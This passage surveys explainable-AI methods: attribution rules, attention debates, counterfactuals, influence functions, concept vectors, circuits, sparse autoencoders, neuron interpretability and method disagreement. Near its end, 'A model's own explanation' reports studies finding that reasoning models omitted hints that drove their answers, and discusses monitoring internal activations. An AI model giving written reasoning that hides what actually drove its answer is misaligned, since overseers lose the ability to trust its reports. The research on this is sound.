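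Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input if all the network's nonlinear functions are ReLUs. The rule in effect replaces each function's slope with its output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the slope. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same result with a different derivation. The ε-rule therefore also gives a score of 0 in the saturation example.

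The rule can fail badly with other activation functions. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores in such networks were concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful. LRP has other rules, including one that gives extra weight to positive signals, and analysts often use different rules in different layers. The equivalence does not hold for these combinations.

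DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced in its best-known form, deals with saturation by comparing every unit with its value for a reference input:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ) ] · rⱼ

The bars mark the values for the reference input. The calculation starts from the difference between the two predictions. In the saturation example with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT treats this as a slope of ½ and gives x the correct score of 1.

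DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients by using the average slope of each unit in place of the average slope of the whole network. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good in most cases, especially for simple models. It failed in recurrent networks that multiply unit outputs together, where DeepLIFT's scores don't add up to the change in the prediction.

### Different scores for the same function

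Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a second requirement, implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input should receive the same attributions, however their designers built them. They illustrate it with these two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only if x₁ is less than 1, and then both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. For the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zero where one is needed, the formulas above give these scores:

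| Method | Saturation example | Network f: x₁, x₂ | Network g: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Only Integrated Gradients satisfies both sensitivity and implementation invariance. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity but gives different explanations for f and g, because its scores depend on which unit subtracts the 1. The gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad depend only on the function, so they are implementation invariant, but they fail sensitivity. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also counts SHAP as implementation invariant, although the usual form of TreeSHAP is an exception.

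Researchers disagree about whether LRP meets the requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it gives different scores for f and g, while Sarpong and Commey consider its standard rules invariant for some types of network. The ε-rule always meets the requirement in networks with only ReLUs, where it is equivalent to gradient times input, but other versions of LRP can violate it.

Guided backpropagation, another early method, changes the backward pass so that only positive signals get through a ReLU. It gives x₂ a score of 0 in network f for every input, even though raising x₂ can lower the output. Its heatmaps look sharp but barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

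### Coarser maps with Grad-CAM

Scores for single pixels can be hard to read as a picture. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that works on larger regions, using the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer consists of many feature maps, which are small grids recording where in the image the network has detected a certain pattern. An earlier method, CAM, also used these maps but required a particular design in the layers after them. Grad-CAM uses gradients to avoid this restriction:

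αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the kth feature map and Z is the number of positions in it. The first line averages the slope of the class score over all positions, which gives one weight per feature map. The second line adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values, so the result shows evidence for the class but none against it. The method then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image. In tests, the maps helped untrained users tell which of two networks was stronger.

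Grad-CAM can hide evidence because it averages gradients across the image. If the score rises with a feature map's values on the left of the image and falls equally fast with those on the right, the feature map gets a weight of zero and disappears from the heatmap. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying the gradient and the value at each position before summing over the feature maps. Grad-CAM's values do not add up to the prediction, so they can suggest which regions the network used but not how much each one contributed.

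### The dispute over attention

Models that process text often contain an attention mechanism, which seems to provide an explanation without extra computation. In the simpler models of the 2010s, the network computed a vector hₜ for each word and made its prediction from a weighted sum of these vectors, Σₜ αₜhₜ. The attention weights αₜ are positive and sum to 1. Many researchers displayed them as a heatmap over the words, assuming that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the prediction.

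In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption, mainly on LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. They first compared attention weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.37 for movie reviews and ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across all their datasets. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 for movie reviews.

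Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction essentially the same. For many other texts, they also found very different weights that gave essentially the same prediction. A likely reason is that an LSTM mixes information between words, so the vector at "was" may also contain information about "waste".

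Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment. The trained model computes its attention weights, but no model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average movie review had 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Attention was also not needed on two of the news datasets, where fixing all the weights to be equal barely reduced performance.

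Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that looked at every word in isolation. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

| Weights given to the simple model | Movie reviews | Diabetes diagnosis |
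|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the imitating LSTM | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped the simple model most, so they contained information about which words matter. The imitating model's weights did much worse, except on a dataset about anaemia, where they matched the original ones. But the existence of the imitating models supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating attention as the one true account of a prediction, but argue that it can still offer a plausible explanation, if not necessarily a faithful one.

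*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for words should use attention when gradients, propagation methods and LIME exist for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied tasks where attention does correlate well with feature importance and concluded from experiments with people that it still did not work as an explanation.

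### Methods for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many layers of attention. Attention rollout combines them by averaging each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents information that skips the attention step, and then multiplying the results. But it leaves out the other calculations in each layer, so the objection that attention is only part of the model still applies.

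Several recent studies use LRP instead. The original rules divide up sums, but a transformer also multiplies computed quantities, for example when it applies attention weights to the vectors for words. AttnLRP (2024) added rules for these steps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to score the input tokens of models that process images and text, with the aim of reducing false statements in their answers.

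Writing LRP rules for every new architecture is laborious, so *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to basic mathematical operations instead of whole layers. Its software could process 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including a small version of Llama 3.2. This shows that LRP can now run on almost any network, but it doesn't show that the scores are right.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested faithfulness on models that analyse gene activity in individual cells, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. It ranked genes by their scores and masked them to see how the output changed. LRP was the most faithful method on every architecture tested. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model's internal components with one forward and one backward pass, and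 reports better faithfulness than existing methods on standard benchmarks. Success in such tests does not guarantee that a word's score matches the effect of deleting that word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that the two can differ.

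## Explanations other than feature scores: counterfactuals, training examples, concepts and circuits

Researchers have developed other kinds of explanation for questions that feature scores leave unanswered. A refused applicant cannot work out from a score of 20 percentage points for credit use how much of the balance to pay off. The score also does not show which past borrowers' records led the model to associate heavy card use with risk, or what happens inside a neural network between the application and the prediction. Like feature scores, each of these other kinds of explanation can give several different accounts of the same model.

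### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Its authors, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, find such changes by solving

argmin over x′ of max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

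Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is an altered copy, y′ is the desired prediction and d is a distance. The first term penalises copies that miss the desired prediction, and the second penalises copies that differ a lot from the original. The computer finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the prediction is close enough to y′. This search adjusts the record while the model's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. It can get stuck at a poor solution, so the computer repeats it from several random starting points. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

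Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far a typical borrower is from the median value of feature k. Dividing by MADₖ makes a change count less when the feature varies widely among borrowers. As in the lasso, the absolute values tend to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, and an applicant with a risk of 24 per cent uses 53 per cent of the available credit and has a six-year-old credit file. Near this applicant, the risk falls by 0.45 points for each percentage point of credit use paid off and by 3 points for each extra year of file age. Credit use has a median absolute deviation of 20 points and a standard deviation of 25, and file age has 3 years and 6 years. With these invented numbers, three changes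 each bring the risk down to exactly 15 per cent:

| Change | Distance in MADs | Distance in standard deviations | Sum of squared standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use falls to 33% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Credit file ages to 9 years | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Credit use falls to 43% and file ages to 7.5 years | 1 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

With the suggested distance, paying down the cards and waiting three years are equally near. Waiting is the nearest of the three changes if distance is measured in standard deviations, and squaring the differences favours doing some of both. All three statements are true of the model, but the applicant would get different advice from each.

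Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they searched for the nearest record with an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Using ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 28.9. Switching to the distance based on median deviations kept the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5.

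Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the prediction depended on race. The answers for white students left race unchanged, so someone who saw only those would have had no sign of the bias. A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is therefore not evidence that the model's predictions don't depend on that feature.

A lender can exploit this. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the lender prefers to change as few features as possible, the best of five valid counterfactuals is an income of €28,000 and being male. If it prefers the smallest total distance after rescaling the features, the best is an income of €26,000, a permanent job and being 31. A lender that wants to hide its model's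 reliance on gender can look at all five and then announce the second criterion.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect this kind of selection, using census data and a popular counterfactual program. The simulated provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor found nothing suspicious in the first ten cases, but after checking 100 found eight in which the provider had passed over a better counterfactual. This auditor had the provider's code and random seeds, which a refused applicant would not have.

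Honest lenders also have to choose which counterfactual to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one person in an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying answers. Giving the applicant several counterfactuals would help, but they may still not be useful advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a model's features do not correspond neatly to actions in the world. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may also score lower on length of employment, so the new application could fail even though the applicant now has the income specified in the letter.

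### Training examples

A model's predictions depend on its training data, so another way to explain a prediction is to identify the training examples that most affected it. The natural test is to remove one borrower from the data, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Testing every borrower this way would require a separate training run for each. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the change without retraining.

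Let θ be the model's weights after training on n examples, and let L(z) be its error, or loss, on example z. Removing z changes the weights by approximately

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

and changes the loss on another example z′ by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on z changes with each weight. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ. If the second expression is positive, removing z would make the model worse on z′, so z was a helpful example.

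A simple example shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose ten defaulted loans cost a bank an average of £2,000 each, one of them cost £11,000, and a model predicts the average for every loan. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the expensive loan is 2,000 − 11,000 = −9,000. The formula estimates that removing this loan would lower the model's prediction by £900, to £1,100. The true average of the other nine is £1,000. With 1,000 loans, the error in the estimated change would be only about 0.1 per cent.

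The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the loss of a neural network is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones, such as the 50-layer image network ResNet-50. Their accuracy also varied with the training settings and the prediction being explained. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) re-examined these experiments and suggested that the procedures for validating the estimates may cause some of the apparent fragility.

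Validation is difficult because the results of retraining vary too. A network starts from random weights and receives its examples in random order, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. The effect of removing one borrower can be smaller than this random variation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check that reduces the variation by averaging over 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trains one small language model on all the data and 50 more that each leave out one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Models with the same seed share their starting weights and data order. The averages provide a reasonably stable target, but for only 50 examples.

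The estimates can also mislead someone who wants to change a model. The formula adds up the effects of individual examples, so it can miss the effect of removing a whole group of similar ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

Other methods of tracing predictions to training data identify different examples, and which method does best varies from test to test. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Influence functions remain useful for cleaning data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends tracing predictions to training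 examples to deal with outliers and wrong labels. A person can check a suspicious label directly.

### Concepts

Doctors and loan officers usually reason with concepts broader than a pixel or a single number. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which test whether a network's prediction depends on a concept chosen by a person. To test whether stripes matter to an image network's "zebra" score, a researcher collects striped pictures and random ones, and records how strongly the units in one layer respond to each picture. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses, called activations. The concept activation vector is the direction v that points from the random set towards the striped set.

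For a given photograph, the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

S = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the layer's activations for the photograph and h is the calculation from that layer to the zebra score. A positive S means that a small step in the direction of stripes would raise the score. The researcher reports the percentage of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

The result depends on the pictures used to represent the concept. Suppose the layer has two units and the gradient is (1, −1). If one set of striped pictures gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If another set gives (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is −0.2. The two directions are only 16 degrees apart, but they lead to opposite conclusions about stripes. Kim and colleagues guarded against chance results by repeating the test with many sets of random pictures, but this does not show which pictures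 best represent stripes or which layer to examine.

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model, which has the concepts built in. Their model for knee X-rays first predicts clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then calculates the severity of arthritis from those signs alone. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that value and see how the predicted severity changes. Training such a model requires examples labelled with every concept.

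The second step is readable if it is a simple formula, but the first step is still a neural network. Concept scores can also carry hidden information. If the model gives bone spurs a probability of 0.71 in one X-ray and 0.74 in another, the difference may encode something else about the image that helps predict the diagnosis. In 2021 Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to show that concept predictions often did not depend on the part of the image that showed the concept. Models built on different concepts might also predict equally well, so a bank could explain the same refusals with "financial strain" and "payment discipline" or with "stability" and "experience with credit".

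### Circuits

Some researchers try to describe the computation inside a network by looking for circuits, connected parts that carry out an identifiable task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network's behaviour has only one such explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to test a huge number of possible explanations. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and had learned XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

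Simpler logical steps can produce XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To explain a network that computes XOR, a researcher has to state which steps it uses and which units carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for logical steps that matched the activations of its units. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

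They also started from an algorithm and searched for units that behave like its steps. To check a match, they replaced the activations of some units with the values those units take for a different input, and tested whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each, so the same network passed a strict causal test as an implementation of two different algorithms.

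Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

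These are toy networks, and nobody can search a language model as thoroughly. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, and running a circuit on its own does not show whether the full network relies on it. A stricter test would also require that the excluded parts make no difference. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this still left more than one explanation. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. Uniqueness does matter to someone who wants to know which procedure the network follows.

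### Sparse autoencoders

An explanation made of neurons, the individual units of a network, is readable only if each neuron has an understandable role. But in 2020 researchers described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a study of a small language model, Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons are not natural units for human understanding.

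The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three concepts as three different directions in the plane of their activations, so each neuron responds to more than one concept. This works as long as few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts a layer's activations a into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct a from z:

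z = ReLU(W(a − c) + b)

â = Dz + c

Training chooses W, D, b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a lasso-style penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Researchers often call the entries of z features, but "latents" avoids confusion with a model's inputs. Researchers work out what a latent represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

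Many researchers hoped that these latents were the concepts the model used. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, and they differed only in their random starting weights.

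An algorithm then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximise the total similarity. Each latent has one set of weights that detects it and another that writes it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if both sets of weights led to the same pairing with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1. Only 42 per cent of latents had a counterpart by this standard. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

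Many unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

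The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of latents grew, and it was higher for autoencoders trained with the lasso-style penalty than for those that kept the k largest entries. Earlier studies of the language model GPT-2, which used the penalty and fewer latents, had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one of several possible ways to divide up a model's activations, which is useful but is not a complete list of the concepts in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that, without further assumptions, no autoencoder of any design can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the data.

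### The return to single neurons

Neurons do not have this problem with random seeds, because training the model has already fixed them. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had abandoned them too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They measured how well a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model M:

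faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. The value m(C) is this preference when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation, and m(∅) is the preference when every unit is set to its average. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95.

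Earlier comparisons had recorded a layer's output after it mixes its neurons together. Recording the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues had chosen the neurons with Integrated Gradients. When they switched to a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, which matched the circuits made of latents. Part of the earlier case against neurons had therefore come from where researchers measured activations and how they scored neurons.

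Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire went further in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped find. Flaws in the old image network's design had made its last layers hard to understand. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

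Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Some jobs look unrelated until someone traces how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself". The percentages are preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

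Shone and Dunlap (2026), in Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention "John". A researcher who looks only at inputs could call this neuron a mixture of unrelated topics and miss its shared effect on the output.

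*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), measured how many neurons matter for each token of text. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the studied activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text.

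A reply by the group inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 models with the same limit on the error. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and the largest model, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron on the list has a clear meaning, the list is too long to read, so researchers still have to choose which part to report. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's estimate that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job.

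Using neurons as the units of a circuit removes the variation that comes from training a separate autoencoder, but circuit explanations are still not unique. Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of competing explanations in circuits of ordinary neurons.

### A model's own explanation

Language models can also produce written explanations of their answers. Many write out reasoning before answering, and a user can prompt any of them for reasons afterwards. These explanations are easy to read, but they are generated by the same process as the answer and may not mention what the answer depended on.

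Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out in about 75 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 61 per cent. In those responses, the comparison points to the hint as the cause, but the written reasoning justifies the answer in other ways.

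Both models are now old, and their rates may not apply to current ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a technique that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. It revealed reasoning steps that did not appear in the model's output. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring methods that examine a model's internal activations directly.

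## How often explanation methods disagree, and what practitioners do about it

A data scientist can quickly run LIME, a version of SHAP and several gradient methods on the same prediction. Small invented examples show that the results can conflict, but measuring how often they do requires real data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which gave the problem its name. They also asked data scientists how they deal with it.

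### What counts as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two of them (88 per cent) said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) said they had often run into disagreement between methods. The researchers recruited the interviewees through mailing lists, mainly those of the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the interviewees probably use more methods than most data scientists.

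Twenty-four of the 25 practitioners interviewed said that scores from different methods, such as LIME's weights and SHAP's shares of a prediction, are not directly comparable. Instead, interviewees typically compared the top five to ten features and saw a disagreement if two methods listed different ones. Most also cared about the order of the top features and the direction of their effects. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

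From these answers, Krishna and colleagues defined six measures of agreement. To see how they work, suppose two methods explain the same predicted risk of default and give these invented scores:

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent delinquency | +12 | 1 | +0.9 | 1 |
| Credit in use | +8 | 2 | −0.4 | 3 |
| Age of credit file | −5 | 3 | −0.3 | 4 |
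| Income | −4 | 4 | −0.6 | 2 |
| Size of loan | +1 | 5 | +0.1 | 5 |

The ranks depend on the size of the scores and ignore their signs. Four of the measures use only the top k features, and the other two use any set of features the analyst chooses. With k = 3 for the first four and all five features for the others, the results are:

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both methods list | 0.67 |
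| Rank agreement | share that both list in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | share that both list with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | share that both list in the same position with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features that both put in the same order | 0.80 |

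Both methods have delinquency and credit in use in their top three, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only delinquency has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Spearman's correlation for n features is

1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The five features form ten pairs, and the methods order eight of them the same way. The exceptions are income with credit in use, and income with the age of the file.

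The same two explanations therefore score from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the measure. Chance accounts for part of this range, since two random rankings have an average pairwise rank agreement of 0.5 but an average rank correlation of 0. Rank agreement is also very strict. If two methods ranked the features in the same order, except that one moved the last feature to the top, every feature would have a different position and rank agreement would be 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby positions. It gives the original two explanations a score of 0.56, and it also showed more agreement than the strict version on real data.

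### Six methods on four datasets

The main experiment compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether a defendant's COMPAS score is high or low | 7 | logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees, neural network |
| German Credit | whether a loan applicant is a high or low risk | 20 | the same four types |
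| AG News | the topic of a news text | its words | LSTM |
| ImageNet | the object in a photograph | pixels or regions | ResNet-18, an image network |

Tree models have no usable gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them. For sampling-based methods, the researchers used either enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, or far more than earlier work recommended. So random noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found. They called a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation was below 0.5 or any other measure was below 0.75.

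On the two tabular datasets, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently conflicted. The first pair measures sensitivity, and the second estimates contributions. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant, meaning that features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's.

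Feature agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two random rankings would, on average, share 71 per cent of their top five features. A score near the 0.75 threshold is therefore weak evidence that two methods agree.

Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network compared with logistic regression, and for German Credit compared with COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain and that more features leave more room for disagreement. Rank agreement also falls as the number of features grows because chance matches become rarer. Two random rankings put a given feature in the same position one time in seven on COMPAS and one time in 20 on German Credit. When the researchers added datasets with up to 128 features and used measures without this problem, disagreement did not change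 drastically. But on the largest dataset, LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods.

On the news texts, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of the words in a typical text. Most pairs of methods rarely put a word in the same position. Their rank agreement was below 0.1, though still better than the 0.02 or so expected by chance. The plain gradient and gradient times input, which conflicted on the tabular data, shared 61 per cent of their top words.

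The image results depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, such as a dog or the background. Their rank correlation was 0.90, and they agreed on 95 per cent of the top regions. The two methods work in much the same way, and the maps usually divide a photograph into only a few regions, so their rankings were unlikely to differ much. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. A correlation over tens of thousands of pixels can be low even if two heatmaps highlight the same object, because it also depends on the order of pixels within the object and in the background.

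### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, each pair explaining why the neural network had rated a defendant as high-risk. In 68 per cent of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

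The researchers hand-picked the defendants, so this figure does not measure how often people would see disagreement in ordinary work. They write in the main text that they chose cases of high disagreement, but in an appendix that they chose the cases with the highest rank correlation. The participants' judgements matched the measures in two clear cases. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients saw at least some disagreement.

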